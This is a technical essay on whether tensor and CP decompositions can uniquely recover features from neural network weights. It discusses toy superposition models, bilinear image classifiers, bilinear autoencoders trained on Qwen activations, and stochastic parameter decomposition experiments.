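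Antipodal pairs merge for a different reason. The squares of ⟨u,x⟩ and ⟨−u,x⟩ are equal, so two features with opposite directions and outputs p and q become the single term (p+q)⊗u⊗u. Odd powers also merge the pair. Cubes, for example, give (p−q)⊗u⊗u⊗u, so the table lists no degree for the antipodal pair. A bias can distinguish the two features, because (⟨u,x⟩ + c)² and (−⟨u,x⟩ + c)² are different functions when c is not zero.

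In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) regard this merging as an advantage, because a single quadratic term can represent a concept that uses both signs of a direction. That is reasonable if the two signs belong to one concept, but in the toy models an antipodal pair holds two separate features, so a method that merges them loses one.

### Trained weights are not generic

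Training tends to produce regular arrangements of features, and theorems that hold for almost all choices of components can fail for them. Shi and colleagues note that several shapes in the toy models occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces. For example, ten dimensions can split into five perpendicular planes with a pentagon of features in each, which makes 25 features. If there are at least as many outputs as hidden units, Domanov and De Lathauwer's theorem guarantees uniqueness for almost every squared layer with 10 inputs and up to 45 units. But in each plane of this example, three squares can replace the five, so 15 units can compute the same function, and the function does not determine the 25 features.

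This calculation may be too pessimistic, since the pentagons come from ReLU models. According to Shi and colleagues, Scherlis and colleagues studied a toy model with a quadratic objective and found that it favours one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms small polytopes. A squared layer might therefore learn directions that are closer to generic. However, correlated features can produce clusters of similar directions, and then a decomposition may be unique in theory but very sensitive to error.

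A trained layer is also unlikely to have exactly the rank of the function it approximates. If a layer with 60 units learns a task with 40 features, small leftover errors will usually give its tensor rank 60. Recovering the features would then require the best approximation with 40 terms. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, point out that a best approximation with a given number of terms may not exist, and that the set of tensors without one has positive volume. The same thing happens with the quintic 5x⁴y, which sums of two fifth powers can approximate arbitrarily closely but never equal. They also cite work on compression by Zagitov and colleagues, in which the factorisation closest to the original weights did not always best preserve the model's behaviour.

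Some features may not correspond to single directions. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which a quantity varies along a curve or a concept takes up several dimensions. Blocks of higher rank would describe such features better than rank-one CP terms.

### Agreement between bilinear image models

One way to test whether learned parts are arbitrary is to train several networks and compare them. Pearce and colleagues did this with small bilinear networks that classify images of handwritten digits, comparing the eigenvectors of the quadratic function that gives each digit's score. The top eigenvectors often looked like strokes of the digit.

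The top eigenvectors for the same digit had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 across training runs, which correspond to angles of 37 and 26 degrees. These are averages over all digits and five runs, and the similarity was generally higher for larger models. Two random directions in several hundred dimensions would have a cosine similarity close to zero, so the networks learned similar functions.

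The result has little bearing on tensor uniqueness, because the eigenvectors depend only on the quadratic function and not on the hidden units that compute it. When the eigenvectors agree, the functions agree, but the hidden units may still differ.

In the same experiments, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit were of appreciable size, and keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered the accuracy by only about 0.01%. This suggests that the function for each digit is nearly low rank, but the whole tensor need not be low rank, because different digits can use different directions.

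Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task with a known answer. They trained a network to say whether an image resembles a particular picture of a "1" or its negative. The decomposition consistently gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target picture. They found it without data, whereas earlier solutions to the same puzzle, for a standard network, required the dataset and a hint. The method can therefore recover a known feature from trained weights, but this is the easiest case for uniqueness because there is a single dominant square and no other large one for it to mix with.

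### Bilinear autoencoders

Another approach is to look for features in a network's activations. One could treat the activations as mixtures of independent signals and decompose their fourth cumulant, although for a pentagon of equally sparse features that cumulant is the same in every direction. A more common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The dictionary entries are called the autoencoder's *latents*.

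A *bilinear autoencoder* uses quadratic latents instead. It reconstructs xxᵀ, the matrix of all pairwise products of entries in the activation vector x. Each latent i has a matrix Wᵢ and takes the value xᵀWᵢx. The reconstruction is the sum of the matrices Wᵢ weighted by these values. A penalty encourages each latent to respond to few inputs.

In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained bilinear autoencoders on activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They could compare two autoencoders exactly from the weights alone, because the map from xxᵀ to its reconstruction is linear. Autoencoders of the simplest type that differed only in their random seed were more than 99% similar. The similarity fell considerably between the densest and the sparsest settings.

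In their 2026 study, Dooms and colleagues also compared individual latents, after matching them between autoencoders as closely as possible. The autoencoders were trained on Qwen 3.5 and differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by only 15–50%, while the global similarity was above 90% for similar penalties. Dooms and colleagues suggest that if different dictionaries capture the same structure, which one is easiest to interpret matters more than which one is true.

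This looks like the rotation problem, and for one type of autoencoder it is. If the matrices Wᵢ can have any rank, mixing the latents by a rotation leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and only the sparsity penalty favours one dictionary over another. The situation is different if every latent is a square, with Wᵢ = wᵢwᵢᵀ. The reconstruction map is then the order-four tensor

Σ wᵢ⊗wᵢ⊗wᵢ⊗wᵢ.

For vectors of length 1,024, as in the 2025 experiments, almost every such tensor with fewer than 45 million terms has a unique decomposition. The 2025 dictionaries had 16,384 latents, so two generic autoencoders of this type with exactly the same reconstruction map would have the same latents, apart from signs and order.

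These experiments show that dictionaries depend on training choices, but they do not contradict the uniqueness theorems, which assume exactly equal tensors. The maps in the experiments were not exactly equal. The similarity score depends on the square of the difference between the two tensors, so it can be high even when the difference is large. If both tensors have the same norm, a score of 99% corresponds to a difference of 14% of that norm, and a score of 90% to 45%. A difference that large allows many different latents. The autoencoders in the 2026 comparison were also trained with different penalties, so there was no reason to expect them to produce the same dictionary.

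They also cannot show whether any dictionary is correct, because nobody knows the true features of Qwen. Some evidence suggests that squares are the wrong form for those features. In every layer that Dooms and colleagues tested, latents that combined several squares reconstructed better than single squares, and unrestricted quadratic latents did better still. Most of the combined latents needed no more than about five dimensions.

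### Experiments with known features

The closest thing to a direct test is *parameter decomposition*, which splits a network's weights into parts that the network uses on different inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version and recovered the known parts of the superposition toy model up to a small error. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced it with a method that is more reliable and needs less compute.

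Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components, possibly more than the rank of the matrix. For every input, a small auxiliary network estimates how important each component is. The method then weakens the unimportant components by random amounts and trains the whole system to keep the output the same. A penalty keeps the importance values low, so each input relies on as few components as possible.

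On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 20 pieces. Five of them matched the five columns of W, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 1% of the correct values. The other 15 shrank to almost nothing. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the cosine similarity was again 1.000.

Tensor uniqueness cannot explain this success, because W is a matrix and the rotation problem applies to it. The five directions are identifiable because each input uses only a few of them, which is a property of the data, not of W. The test is also easier than the real problem, because every feature has its own input coordinate and its direction is a column of W, whereas the features in a trained language model are not known beforehand.

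Because the method uses data, the hidden width does not limit it either. Bushnaq and colleagues also applied it to the disputed network with 50 hidden units and 100 inputs. It split the matrix that feeds the hidden units into 100 pieces, one for each input, and the output matrix into 50 pieces that seemed to act together as one. The earlier method had found 100 separate parts in the output matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a badly chosen setting. A uniqueness theorem would be useful when two methods with the same aims give different results for such a small network.

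Parameter decomposition now works on small language models, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce the computation by searching only for the parts that process chosen inputs. They extracted the part of a four-block transformer that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation needed for a full decomposition. In a 12-block model, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs. Such interventions are good evidence that the parts contribute to the model's behaviour, but they do not rule out a different decomposition that would work equally well.

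No published experiment appears to have applied a CP or block decomposition to the weights of a trained layer with known features and compared the resulting terms with those features. In their August 2026 survey, Tarasov and colleagues describe interpretability as one of the least developed uses of tensor methods for language models and list only three substantive works, none of which attempts this comparison. Pearce and colleagues study bilinear layers, PolySAE adds quadratic and cubic terms to a sparse autoencoder, and TensorLens writes an entire transformer as an order-four tensor that changes with the input.

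A small model would be enough for the experiment. A squared layer with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 20 hidden units could learn a function made of 12 known squares. Sivan's algorithm can handle up to 14 generic squares at this size. But the trained tensor would not have rank exactly 12, so the decomposition would require an approximate method, repeated from several starting points. If the 12 recovered terms matched the known squares while the 20 hidden units did not, the decomposition would have found features that the weights do not show directly.
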